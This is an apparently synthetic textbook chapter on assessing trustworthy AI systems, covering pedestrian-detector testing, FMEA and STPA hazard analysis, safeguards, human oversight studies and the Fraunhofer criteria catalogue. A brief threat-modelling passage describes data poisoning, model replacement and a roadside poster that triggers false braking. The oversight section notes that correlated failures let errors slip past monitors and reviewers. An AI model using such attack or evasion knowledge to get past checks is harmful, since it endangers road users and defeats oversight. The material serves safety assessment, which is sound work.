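# Risk Assessment, Safeguards and Testing for Trustworthy AI Systems: Criteria and Tools

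## What is being tested, and why ordinary software testing is not enough

Trustworthiness assessment means showing that an AI system is reliable, secure, fair and controllable enough for its intended use. An assessor works out what harm the system could do, and the developer adds safeguards against it. Both need criteria that the system must meet and tools to check whether it does. Engineers have long done something similar for ordinary software, but their methods only partly carry over, because a machine learning system learns its behaviour from data and nobody writes that behaviour down.

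### Programmed and learned behaviour

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to build a car system with two parts, a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images and a controller that brakes for them. The controller follows a short rule that a programmer wrote: if the detector reports a pedestrian closer than a set distance, brake. Anyone can read the rule, and a tester can check it by entering distances on either side of the limit. The detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, and none of its code describes a pedestrian. It takes in pixels and outputs boxes around the people it detects, each with a confidence score.

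Testing normally starts from a specification. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, is based on the assumption that engineers have specified each component fully and can check each refinement against its specification. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a learned component breaks that assumption, because rules can only partly specify a category like "pedestrian" and examples have to supply the rest. Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out anyone in a wheelchair, as the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" would include them, but it still gives a tester nothing to apply to an image. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that deciding whether an array of pixels fits a definition requires definitions of all the other concepts in that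 definition, and those have no complete definition either.

The white paper concludes that the data set must count as part of the specification. That seems right, but it means that a gap in the examples is also a gap in the specification, and a test that draws on the same examples will not reveal it. Training is not a check either, because a trained model is correct with respect to its training set by construction, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Engineers can still state the top-level goal ("identify pedestrians"), trace it to a hazard, and write careful requirements for the data. But they lack the layer between the goal and the data requirements, where a programmer would have spelled out how to reach the goal.

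Testers of conventional software also rely on testing each small unit separately and combining the results. Poretschkin explains in *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* that a neural network usually has to be tested as a whole. When the input can be any street scene, it is very hard to say how much of the possible input a set of tests has covered. Mathematicians can prove limits on the outputs of certain network designs, but this is not yet practical for many applications.

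The detector is also sensitive to small changes. The car acts only if the detector's confidence passes some threshold, so a slight change in the image can make the system miss a pedestrian. Programmed software has thresholds too, but the programmer knows where they lie. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue of assessment criteria from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, illustrate the problem with an autonomous vehicle that misses pedestrians because of image noise, but report no experiment. Other studies have measured the effects of more ordinary changes. When Bennaceur and colleagues varied only the brightness and contrast of clothing, the detector mostly kept finding adults, but in at least one case the car braked late for a brightly dressed adult. The detectors in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) missed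 people more often whenever a joint was out of sight. The average gap was 21.1% for ankles, knees and hips, which a parked car can hide, and 4.7% for eyes, ears and nose.

### The AI component and its embedding

The detector always works alongside other components, so Poretschkin and colleagues separate the *AI component* (the trained model and the steps that prepare its input and process its output) from the *embedding* (the ordinary software and technical components around it). It makes sense to count human procedures as part of the embedding too, since they also affect what happens to an output. The AI component and the embedding together form the AI system. Drawing the system's boundary takes some judgement. For example, software that checks the detector's outputs for consistency belongs to the system under assessment, but the module that plans the car's route does not.

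*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete example. SMIRK is an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. When its radar picks up an object, ordinary code computes the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a trained pedestrian detector. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a second trained model compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much. A few hand-written rules then check that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. SMIRK sends the brake signal only if the detection passes both checks.

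Testing the model alone can understate or overstate how well the whole system will perform. Borg and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half, so a box of the wrong size around a real pedestrian counted as a false alarm, even though braking would have been the right response. Bennaceur and colleagues swapped in a larger detector, and its score on a standard accuracy measure rose from 0.47 to 0.55, yet at short distances the car still braked too late. They attribute this to the longer computing time, 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. (A car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra time, so some other cause may have contributed.) Changing the surrounding system did help. They kept the original detector but made the car brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85%, and collisions with children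 fell from every run to 2 in 25.

### What can go wrong, from data to operation

An AI system's life cycle consists of data, development and operation. During development, engineers build both the AI component and the embedding. Each part has its own typical failures.

The usual problem with data is that something is missing or mislabelled. Bennaceur and colleagues' initial detector, trained on a general collection of photographs called COCO, consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut the collision rate in the failing scenarios from 100% to zero in normal weather, while training on fifty hand-labelled examples of the failures had almost no effect. Some gaps come from the source of the data. All the children in SMIRK's simulator are boys and all the road workers are men, so Borg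 and colleagues could not have balanced those groups by gender however carefully they sampled.

A neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, usually start out random. During training, a program repeatedly runs labelled images, the *training data*, through the network. A loss function measures how far the results are from the labels, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. Developers choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the network's size, by comparing candidates on separate *validation data*. Because both sets shape the model, a good score on either proves little about how it will perform on new images. Developers must therefore keep the *test data* out of the process until they have finished.

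To keep the data sets separate, Borg and colleagues split SMIRK's images by human figure. The simulator has only eight figures, so a random split would have put near-identical images of the same figure in different sets. Three adults went into the development data (used for training and validation), two other adults into the developers' internal tests, and the remaining three figures, including the only child, into a set for independent verification.

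Even with sound data, reducing one kind of failure can increase another. When Bennaceur and colleagues adjusted the network and its decision thresholds to detect more children, the car braked unnecessarily more often.

The system in which a component is embedded can magnify an error that would otherwise have been harmless. SMIRK always brakes at full power, so every false alarm that gets through becomes an emergency stop. The surrounding system can also lack a fallback when the component is unsure. In the simulation above, graded braking provided that fallback.

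In operation, the system may meet conditions that nobody planned for. The conditions under which a system is meant to work are called its *operational design domain*. SMIRK's is deliberately narrow. It covers only clear daylight on a rural single-lane road with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, so it excludes fog. Bennaceur and colleagues regard moderate fog as something a real car must expect. In their experiments, the original detector consistently missed children at a 50% fog setting, though they did only five runs for each type of pedestrian. Earlier test results can also stop being valid after release because conditions change or the model keeps learning, which is called drift. Poretschkin and colleagues add that people who use the system or are affected by it need a way to intervene and report problems.

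### What "trustworthy" covers

Missed pedestrians are a matter of reliability, but a reliable system can still be untrustworthy. Much European work starts from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which set seven requirements. People must keep control of the system, and it has to be robust and safe. It must protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, and treat people fairly. It should also be good for society and the environment, and someone must be accountable for it. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, completed the guidelines after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. In July 2020 the group published ALTAI, a self-assessment checklist for developers.

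Poretschkin and colleagues adapted these requirements into six *trustworthiness dimensions*, which suit a technical assessment better.

| Dimension | What an assessor asks | A failure in the pedestrian system |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the system treat some people worse without justification? | The detector finds most adults but misses children |
| Autonomy and control | Do people keep enough control over what the system does? | The car brakes for a traffic cone and the driver cannot counteract it |
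| Transparency | Can users and experts follow and reproduce its results? | After a collision, nobody can reconstruct why the detector reported nothing |
| Reliability | Does the AI component perform well on normal, disturbed and unfamiliar input, and does it estimate its own uncertainty realistically? | In fog, the detector recognises an adult too late |
| Safety and security | Does the embedding guard against accidents and attacks? | The camera software crashes and no fallback takes over |
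| Data protection | Do personal data and trade secrets stay protected? | Someone identifies passers-by from street recordings in the training data |

The fairness and reliability failures occurred in the simulations by Bennaceur and colleagues, and the braking failure comes from SMIRK's hazard analysis. The other three are hypothetical.

The two lists do not match exactly. The catalogue splits the Expert Group's robustness and safety requirement into one dimension for reliability and another for safety and security. It covers accountability mainly as auditability, which it places under transparency. It has no dimension for environmental well-being, so a system could do well on all six dimensions without anyone checking how much energy its training used.

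How much each dimension matters also depends on the case. Poretschkin contrasts software that predicts when machines need maintenance, where unfair treatment of users is unlikely, with software that helps judge creditworthiness, where it is a central risk. The dimensions can conflict, too. For example, a developer who publishes every setting of a model to be transparent may give an attacker useful information.

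### From a value to a piece of evidence

A value such as "pedestrians should be safe" cannot be tested directly. SMIRK's documentation shows the steps from this kind of value to a number.

In a workshop, Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high, though they noted that the driver can still brake. From this hazard they derived the requirement that the AI component shall identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar estimates a time to collision under four seconds. No detector finds everyone, so the requirement needed a *test criterion*, a stated condition that the system must meet for one identified risk. Here, the component may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The *metric* is the false negative rate, the share of pedestrians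 that the detector fails to report, and the *threshold* is 7%. The developers ran the model on the internal test data, which contained 61,845 images within that distance. The evidence is the recorded result, a false negative rate of 0.31%.

For the second hazard, the limit was 0.1% false alarms per image within 80 metres. The detector alone reached 0.42%, mostly because it mistook cones and spheres for people. Once the second model screened out unfamiliar images, the figure fell to 0.012% and the system passed.

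The 0.31% rate is far below the 7% limit, but that limit comes from earlier publications rather than from the severity rating, and a reader could fairly ask why it is not 1%. The rate also treats each image separately, whereas a car brakes in response to a stream of images. Borg and colleagues addressed this with a further criterion, that in 99% of five-image sequences the detector may miss a pedestrian at most once, and the model met this criterion too. The data are a more serious limitation. The only child figure was in the verification set, so the internal result covers only adults, in ideal weather, in a simulator. The detector that failed on children in the experiments by Bennaceur and colleagues was also a YOLOv5 model, though trained on different images.

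The choice of metric matters as well. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, argue that current metrics hinder evaluation suited to the application. They sort detection errors into categories by rule, using images in which every pixel is labelled, and compute a filtered miss rate from these categories.

### Four views on adequate proof

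Specialists disagree about what would make such a chain good enough. Introducing the proceedings of a 2024 conference on the subject, Görge, Haedecke and colleagues (2025), in *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments*, wrote that no definitive procedure for AI quality assurance had yet established itself. Four views are in play:

- Assessors should fit the criteria to each application, because a threshold that suits one would be too lax or too strict for another.
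- A system has proved itself when it passes a statistical acceptance test whose error limit and level of confidence the tester fixed beforehand.
- The developer owes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.
- An independent body should certify the processes by which the developer builds and runs its systems, on the assumption that good processes lead to good AI applications.

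Much of the disagreement is about how much can be concluded from a test result. Can test data represent real operation, and can a series of failed attacks show that a system is robust and secure? It is also unclear whether fairness and explainability can be measured numerically at all, and whether methods developed for systems such as pedestrian detectors still work for language models and agents. All of these views depend on test tools and assessors that people must have reason to trust.

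## How risks are found and rated, and how safeguards are chosen

SMIRK's limit of 7% missed pedestrians came from earlier publications. A risk assessment should give a better reason for such a limit by tying it to the harm a miss could cause. In most approaches, an assessor describes the system and its use, identifies hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely each harm is. The developer then chooses safeguards, and someone has to judge whether the risk that remains, called the *residual risk*, is acceptable. They repeat these steps whenever the system or its surroundings change.

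*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences, and a hazard as the source of the risk. It compares estimated risks with a *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that an organisation, regulator or society has decided in advance to accept. Some assessors first roughly rate the possible damage, in a protection needs analysis, to decide which dimensions need a closer look.

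### Describing the system

Much of the risk depends on where the model runs, so an assessor who looks only at the model will misjudge it. *EAM Diagrams* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and Zillner, 2025) gives the example of a driverless train, which is far less likely to hurt anyone if stations have platform edge doors, even with the same software.

One proposal is to describe an AI system in three diagrams, illustrated with the person detector of a driverless vehicle. The Environment Diagram records the intended purpose, the operating conditions, the interfaces, the input and output data, and the people who use, oversee or are affected by the system. The Architecture Diagram follows the data from the camera image to the control signal and marks which components use machine learning. Data and components must alternate in this diagram, so the assessor can see what passes between any two components.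 The Modeling Diagram covers the data sets, the training method, the evaluation metrics and the points where developers may have to go back a step.

An Architecture Diagram of SMIRK would show that a brake signal has to pass the detector, the model that rejects unfamiliar images and the hand-written rules. Any of these can block the signal, which matters when the assessor looks for hazards.

The approach assumes that the system stops learning at release and that the developer has all the information. A company that builds on someone else's model, such as GPT-4, may know nothing about that model's training data. Schnitzer and colleagues say that their diagrams guarantee reproducibility but report no trial in which two people described the same system. They drew up five requirements from interviews with data scientists and judged for themselves that the diagrams met all five.

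### Three ways to find hazards

**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** starts with the system's components. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces each failure to its effect on the whole system. For the pedestrian system, the list might include a dirty camera lens, a detector that misses a person or mistakes a cone for one, and a brake that sticks. For a trained model, the analyst needs to list specific wrong outputs, because different mistakes have different effects. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) gives the example of a 60 km/h sign that the system reads as 120, which could cause dangerous speeding. Reading it as 50 would only slow the car down.

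Engineers do not always predict the effects of faults correctly. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, modelled and simulated 13 realistic faults in an e-bike system, and the effects of five differed from what the engineers had expected. A neural network in open traffic is unlikely to be easier to predict than an e-bike system.

FMEA is less suited to accidents in which every component worked as intended. **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control instead of a chain of component failures. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes the steps. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. Next the analyst looks for *unsafe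 control actions*, works out why each might occur, and derives a safety requirement from each one.

A command can be unsafe because it is missing, unwanted, badly timed, or too short or too long. For SMIRK's brake command, that gives hazards such as these:

- The car does not brake for a pedestrian in its path.
- It brakes at full power on an empty road while another car is following closely.
- It brakes, but too late to avoid a collision.
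- It starts to brake, loses sight of the pedestrian behind a parked van, and releases the brake.

Suppose a child jumps over a puddle in front of the car. The detector finds the child, but the rule against pedestrians in mid-air rejects the detection. Every component has worked as intended, but the car drives on toward the child. An STPA analyst who finds this scenario could require the car to slow down whenever the rule rejects a detection but the radar still reports an object in its path.

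Losses can include more than injuries. *E-LENS* (2025) includes loss of fairness and of reputation, so an analyst could treat later braking for children than for adults as a loss in its own right. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents STPA as filling gaps that FMEA and similar techniques leave. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), however, describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. STPA is also a worst-case method, so it does not estimate how likely a scenario is. An analyst who omits the following car from the control structure will not find the hazard that involves it.

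**Threat modelling** covers deliberate attacks. The analyst asks what someone might want from the system, which parts of it they can reach, and what they could do from there. In the proceedings that Görge and colleagues edited, Awadid and Robert point out that machine learning systems are open to attack throughout the pipeline, from data to operation. Someone who can add pictures to a public image collection could plant mislabelled ones. Someone who can reach the update channel could replace the model. Someone with no access to the system could put up a life-size poster of a pedestrian at the roadside and make passing cars brake. It makes more sense to rate attacks by the access, knowledge and money they require than by how often they have happened, because an attack that nobody has tried may become common within a week of its publication.

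These methods mostly find harms near the car. In *Risk Analysis Technique for the Evaluation of AI Technologies*, Iden, Zwarg and Abdou (2025), of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose a wider search organised as nested loops. For each phase of the life cycle, the analyst goes through causal factors such as energy, data and employment. For each factor, the analyst considers who is affected and how closely they are involved, and then which properties, such as health or fair working conditions, are at stake. At each level the analyst drops whatever is irrelevant.

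Iden and colleagues distinguish five degrees of involvement. In the pedestrian system, these might cover the driver, a passenger, a pedestrian who happens to cross, a distant worker who labels street images for very little pay, and the natural environment. Their own examples include mine dust that harms local people's health and a data centre building that changes the microclimate.

This brings in people whom an FMEA would leave out, but the analyst may struggle to finish. The paper's four phases, eight causal factors and six roles, combined with the seven EU requirements for trustworthy AI, give 1,344 combinations, not counting degrees of involvement. The procedure also has no scale for ranking the remaining effects by importance.

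### Rating severity and likelihood

In FMEA, engineers traditionally score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection, where a high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice in time. They multiply the three scores to get the *risk priority number* and deal with the highest numbers first. Two failures of the pedestrian system, with invented scores, show the problem:

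| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a child at dusk | 9 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| The car brakes hard for a traffic cone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 216 |

The two failures get the same priority, although the first could easily kill someone. The scores only rank failures from better to worse. A severity of 9 is worse than a 6, but nobody has established that it is one and a half times as bad, so it is unclear what multiplying the scores measures. Small disagreements can also reverse the ranking. If one engineer gives the missed child a 5 for detection, its priority number drops to 180 and the cone ranks first. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), all three scores rest on subjective estimates.

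Ranking by severity first, and using the other scores only to break ties, puts the missed child at the top whatever else the team decides. But it also ranks a grave, almost impossible harm above a moderate one that happens every day. As a compromise, a team can rank most failures by the product of their scores but require action on any with a severity of 9 or 10. It can also drop the product and use a table of severity against likelihood, agreeing beforehand which combinations it will not accept.

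Other researchers have tried to make the scores less subjective by using fuzzy logic or by predicting them from past data. This may make scoring more consistent, but the scores are still multiplied together, so 9, 4 and 6 still give 216. Predictive models also need a record of past failures, which a new detector does not have.

That lack of history makes likelihood the harder of the two ratings. A brake manufacturer can count how many brakes have worn out, but a detector does not wear out. If it misses a person in an image, it will normally miss them every time it is shown that image. Its failure rate depends on how often the car meets scenes that the detector gets wrong, so the same model can have very different failure rates in two cities.

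*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates insufficient performance from random hardware failure in its *fault tree*, a diagram that works down from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers set a maximum probability for the accident and divide it among the branches, which limits how often the trained component, here a detector, may fail. They can set this limit without predicting how often the detector will fail, but someone still has to show that it stays within the limit on real roads.

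An assessor can also split the estimate into parts, such as how often a pedestrian steps into the road, how often this happens in the dark, how often the detector misses people in the dark, and how often the driver fails to react. Traffic records may supply the first two, and tests may supply the third. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* assigns a probability to each step to estimate figures such as the annual probability of a given failure.

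Without records or tests, people have to use their judgement. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors write the scenarios themselves and rely mainly on their own expertise. A 2023 review, *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)*, found that the frameworks of the time depended mostly on assessors' subjective answers to questions and checklists. Splitting an estimate into factors makes each guess easier to challenge, but the errors multiply. If all four factors above are half their true values, the result is too low by a factor of sixteen. It would be more honest to give a range and, if the range includes the risk tolerance, to decide based on severity.

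### Where safeguards act

Developers can add safeguards at any point from the data to daily operation:

| Place | Typical safeguards | In the pedestrian system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filling gaps, correcting labels | Add images of children and of people in wheelchairs |
| Model | Changing the training, the network or the decision threshold | Accept detections at a lower confidence |
| Embedding | Plausibility checks, redundancy, runtime monitors, a safe fallback state | Compare the camera with a second sensor; slow down if they disagree |
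| Operation | Human oversight, logging, shutdown | Let the driver override the brake; record each intervention; disable the function if faults increase |

Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the best place for a safeguard may not be where the risk arises. For example, Bennaceur and colleagues tested a detector whose training data had gaps, and graded braking partly made up for them. Developers can sometimes avoid a hazard altogether by narrowing the operational design domain, as SMIRK's developers did when they excluded fog.

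*Redundancy* means having more than one component for the same job. In the traffic-sign study above, several models classify each sign and their weighted vote determines the result. A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks inputs or outputs during operation and responds when something looks wrong. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images is a runtime monitor, but it examines only images in which the detector has detected a pedestrian, so it prevents ghost braking but doesn't help when the detector misses someone.

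A monitor also needs a safe fallback to switch to. A train can usually stop, but a car that stops abruptly in fast traffic creates a new hazard, so its fallback may have to be slowing down and warning the driver. Other safeguards also have side effects. A lower decision threshold, for example, can cause unnecessary braking. Logging doesn't prevent accidents by itself, but investigators need logs to find out why a car failed to brake and to replace guesses with evidence in the next risk assessment.

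### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and a monitor then detects 90% of the missed pedestrians. Of 10,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 100 and the monitor catches 90 of those, so 10 (0.1%) remain undetected.

The calculation is correct only if the monitor catches 90% of the pedestrians the detector missed. Engineers who measure the monitor on ordinary scenes and then multiply the two failure rates are assuming that the failures are independent. But if the detector and the monitor both use the camera, both may fail in the same dark scenes. If the monitor catches only half of the detector's misses, 50 pedestrians (0.5%) remain undetected, five times as many as in the first calculation.

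The 0.5% failure rate is an average over all 10,000 encounters. If 1,000 of them take place in the dark and all the failures happen there, the car fails to respond to 5% of pedestrians in the dark and responds to all of them in daylight.

Engineers call these *dependent failures*, and they weaken redundancy in general. Having several models vote on a traffic sign adds little if developers trained them all on the same images with the same gaps. A radar or thermal camera is more likely to help, because darkness affects it less. Either way, the developer should collect the detector's actual misses and run the monitor on them. Assuming independence is unwise in a deliberate attack, because the attacker can look for a scene in which both fail.

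### How well people catch AI errors

If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake. Developers of many other systems also rely on a person to catch errors that the technical safeguards miss. Recent experiments suggest that people are good at catching obvious errors but bad at catching plausible ones.

The most encouraging result comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated ward, 38 intensive care physicians treated a mannequin with sepsis and saw dose recommendations from a supposed AI. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have overstated how well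 physicians stop unsafe recommendations.

Radiologists did much worse when the errors were less obvious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The effect was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which tested people reading X-rays. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

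The physicians in the sepsis study had to write down their own doses before they saw the recommendation, which may have helped them. But the X-ray readers also had to record their own answers first, and wrong feedback still led some of them to abandon a correct answer.

Errors in finished work are hard to catch too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most participants were intermediate programmers, but even the advanced ones fixed only 57% of the defects.

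A visible failure made participants more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The obvious remedies have had limited success:

- Warnings: in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people misclassified 35% of the images on which a simulated AI was wrong, and 32% if the experimenters had warned them. Without the AI they misclassified 4%.
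- Better displays: Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.
- Doing the work again: in the workshops that *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes, most people whose job was to oversee an AI grading tests started grading the tests themselves. This may catch errors, but it gives up most of the time that the AI was supposed to save.
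- More reviewers: *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people miss more cases when the thing they are looking for is rare. Reviewers who see the same stream of cases can develop the same bias, so their errors become correlated, much like those of two models with the same training data.

Rarity also makes the laboratory figures hard to apply. About a third of the recommendations in the sepsis study were unsafe, and a similar share of the coding tasks had a hidden defect. Someone who oversees a good system may see one error in a thousand cases, and could well miss a larger share of errors than the participants in these studies did. A driver also has much less time to react. SMIRK acts when a collision is less than four seconds away, whereas participants who found a hidden defect in the coding study spent an average of almost eleven minutes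 on the task. Drivers also see badly in the dark, so their failures may coincide with the detector's. An assessor who wants to count the driver as a safeguard should measure how often drivers brake in the scenes that the detector misses.

### Judging the residual risk, and starting again

With the safeguards in place, the assessor estimates each risk again and compares it with the tolerance. If a risk is still too high, the developer can add safeguards, narrow the permitted use or abandon the application. The comparison should cover the worst foreseeable conditions as well as the average. In the example above, the system would meet a tolerance of 1% because it misses 0.5% of pedestrians overall, even though it misses 5% at night. The assessor also has to include the risks that the safeguards introduce, such as ghost braking.

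A risk assessment is valid only for the system the assessor examined. Weimer, Gensch and Koller, also in the proceedings edited by Görge and colleagues, describe risk analysis as a continuous, circular process, and they built software that records each change, who made it and when. A new camera, a retrained model or a move to another city is a reason to return to the system description and check which hazards and estimates the change affects. Apparent improvements call for the same check. In the study by Bennaceur and colleagues, a team that checked only the larger detector's accuracy would have missed its longer computing time.

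## Criteria fitted to each application: the assessment catalogues

Once an assessor has rated the risks and the developer has chosen safeguards, someone has to decide which test results are good enough. One view is that nobody can decide this for AI systems in general. Poretschkin and colleagues compare two handwriting-recognition programs, one that suggests word completions as a person writes and one that verifies signatures on contracts. Suppose both are wrong 2% of the time. The writer sees a wrong suggestion and ignores it, but a company may not discover for months that it has accepted a forged signature. A 2% error limit would be too lax for contracts, but one strict enough for them would rule out a useful writing aid.

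The two programs may also need different metrics. An overall error rate is probably enough for the writing aid. The signature checker needs separate limits on how often it accepts forgeries and how often it rejects genuine signatures, because the two errors do different kinds of damage.

The threshold for a criterion can rise with the stakes, as it does in machine translation. The BLEU score compares a machine translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Poretschkin and colleagues cite a German standardisation roadmap that recommends a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. A letter could score 45 and still give the wrong dose, because one wrong digit barely changes the score. A hospital would want a further criterion for numbers and drug names, which a developer would only think of after looking at how doctors use the letters.

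People who hold this view therefore want a catalogue to prescribe how developers derive and justify their criteria, and to leave the values open. Security testers already work this way with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing IT products, and IT-Grundschutz, a method from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Both base requirements on an analysis of the particular case.

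### The Fraunhofer procedure

Fraunhofer IAIS published its catalogue in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. The developer uses it in two phases, first working down from risks to criteria and then back up from the evidence to a verdict. An outside assessor can check the resulting file or use the catalogue to plan independent tests.

The developer begins with a short profile of the system that covers its task, its inputs and outputs, how far people supervise it, and whether it keeps learning after release. The developer must also name the settings in which nobody should use the system.

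The next step is the protection needs analysis. For each of the six trustworthiness dimensions, the developer uses a table of examples to rate the damage a failure could cause as low, medium or high. For fairness, the rating is high for a system that decides on school admissions, medium for speech recognition and low for software that predicts machine failures. The developer can skip any dimension with a low rating.

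The risk from poor reliability can never be rated low. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if wrong outputs did no real damage, random outputs would do just as well, and the system would not need an assessment. This argument doesn't quite hold, since a hobbyist's playlist generator can be worth having even though a bad song harms nobody. But the rule is still sensible, because it requires every system assessed with the catalogue to show that it works.

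Each remaining dimension splits into *risk areas*, of which the catalogue has 19. Reliability has five, and for a pedestrian detector they might raise these questions:

- **Standard cases:** does it find people in the conditions it was built for?
- **Robustness:** does it still find them when the image is noisy or someone is partly hidden?
- **Intercepting errors:** does it notice when an image is too poor to use at all?
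- **Uncertainty estimation:** when it reports 90% confidence, is it right about 90% of the time?
- **Control of dynamics:** does anyone check whether it recognises new kinds of road user, such as e-scooter riders?

For each area, the developer analyses the risks and sets objectives, which describe when the residual risk would be acceptable. The developer then turns the objectives into criteria, with numbers where possible. Three criteria from the reliability chapter show how much the catalogue leaves open:

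- RE-R-SC-CR-01 covers performance in standard cases. The developer chooses the metrics and a target range for each, and "justification must be provided as to why the chosen metrics are appropriate".
- RE-R-SC-CR-02 concerns "coverage of the application area by the training, test, and validation data set". If a few numbers can describe every input, the simplest check is to divide the possible inputs into a grid and see whether each cell contains data.
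- RE-R-RO-CR-02 covers robustness. The developer again chooses the metrics, and sets a separate target range for each kind of disturbance, such as sensor noise or a change in the weather.

None of these contains a threshold. SMIRK's 7% limit would match the form of the first one, but its developers would also have to explain why 7% is suitable for an emergency brake.

The developer then records *measures*, which include safeguards and tests, for the data, the AI component, the embedding and operation. Each measure needs one or more of three kinds of evidence: documentation, a test report or a description of a process. A real-world test of an apple-sorting machine should, if possible, cover every combination of colour, variety and size. Developers should also look for weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. In one of the catalogue's examples, an image classifier recognised ships by the wave pattern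 on the water, so its developers retrained it on pictures with more varied waves.

Processes are harder to assess. Before release, an assessor can only judge whether a planned process, such as a regular check for drift, would be sufficient. Someone has to return during operation to see whether staff follow it.

At the end of each risk area, the developer compares the evidence with the criteria and records any that the system has missed or only partly met. An unmet criterion does not automatically mean failure. The developer carries it forward to a summary of the dimension, which rates the residual risks together as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The overall verdict follows from these ratings:

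- If the residual risk in any dimension is unacceptable, the system is not trustworthy.
- If it is negligible in every dimension examined, the system is trustworthy.
- If some of it is non-negligible but acceptable, the system can count as trustworthy only if the developer plausibly shows that reducing that risk would conflict with another dimension.

### A credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on small consumer loans. From an applicant's income, debts and account history, the model estimates the probability of default. The bank automatically grants the loan if the probability is low enough and refuses it otherwise, though a refused applicant can ask an employee to look again. The bank might rate the six dimensions as follows:

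| Dimension | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | High | The model controls access to an essential service |
| Autonomy and control | High | A refusal limits what the applicant can do |
| Transparency | High | The bank has to be able to explain a refusal by law |
| Reliability | High | A wrong decision can do major financial damage |
| Safety and security | Medium | Nobody can be injured, but a manipulated model could cost the bank a lot of money |
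| Data protection | High | The model processes account information |

The catalogue gives automated credit lending as an example of a high rating for fairness and reliability, and account information as an example of a high rating for data protection. The other ratings require some judgement. The bank might want to lower the autonomy rating because an employee can overturn a refusal, but at this stage nobody has checked whether employees ever do.

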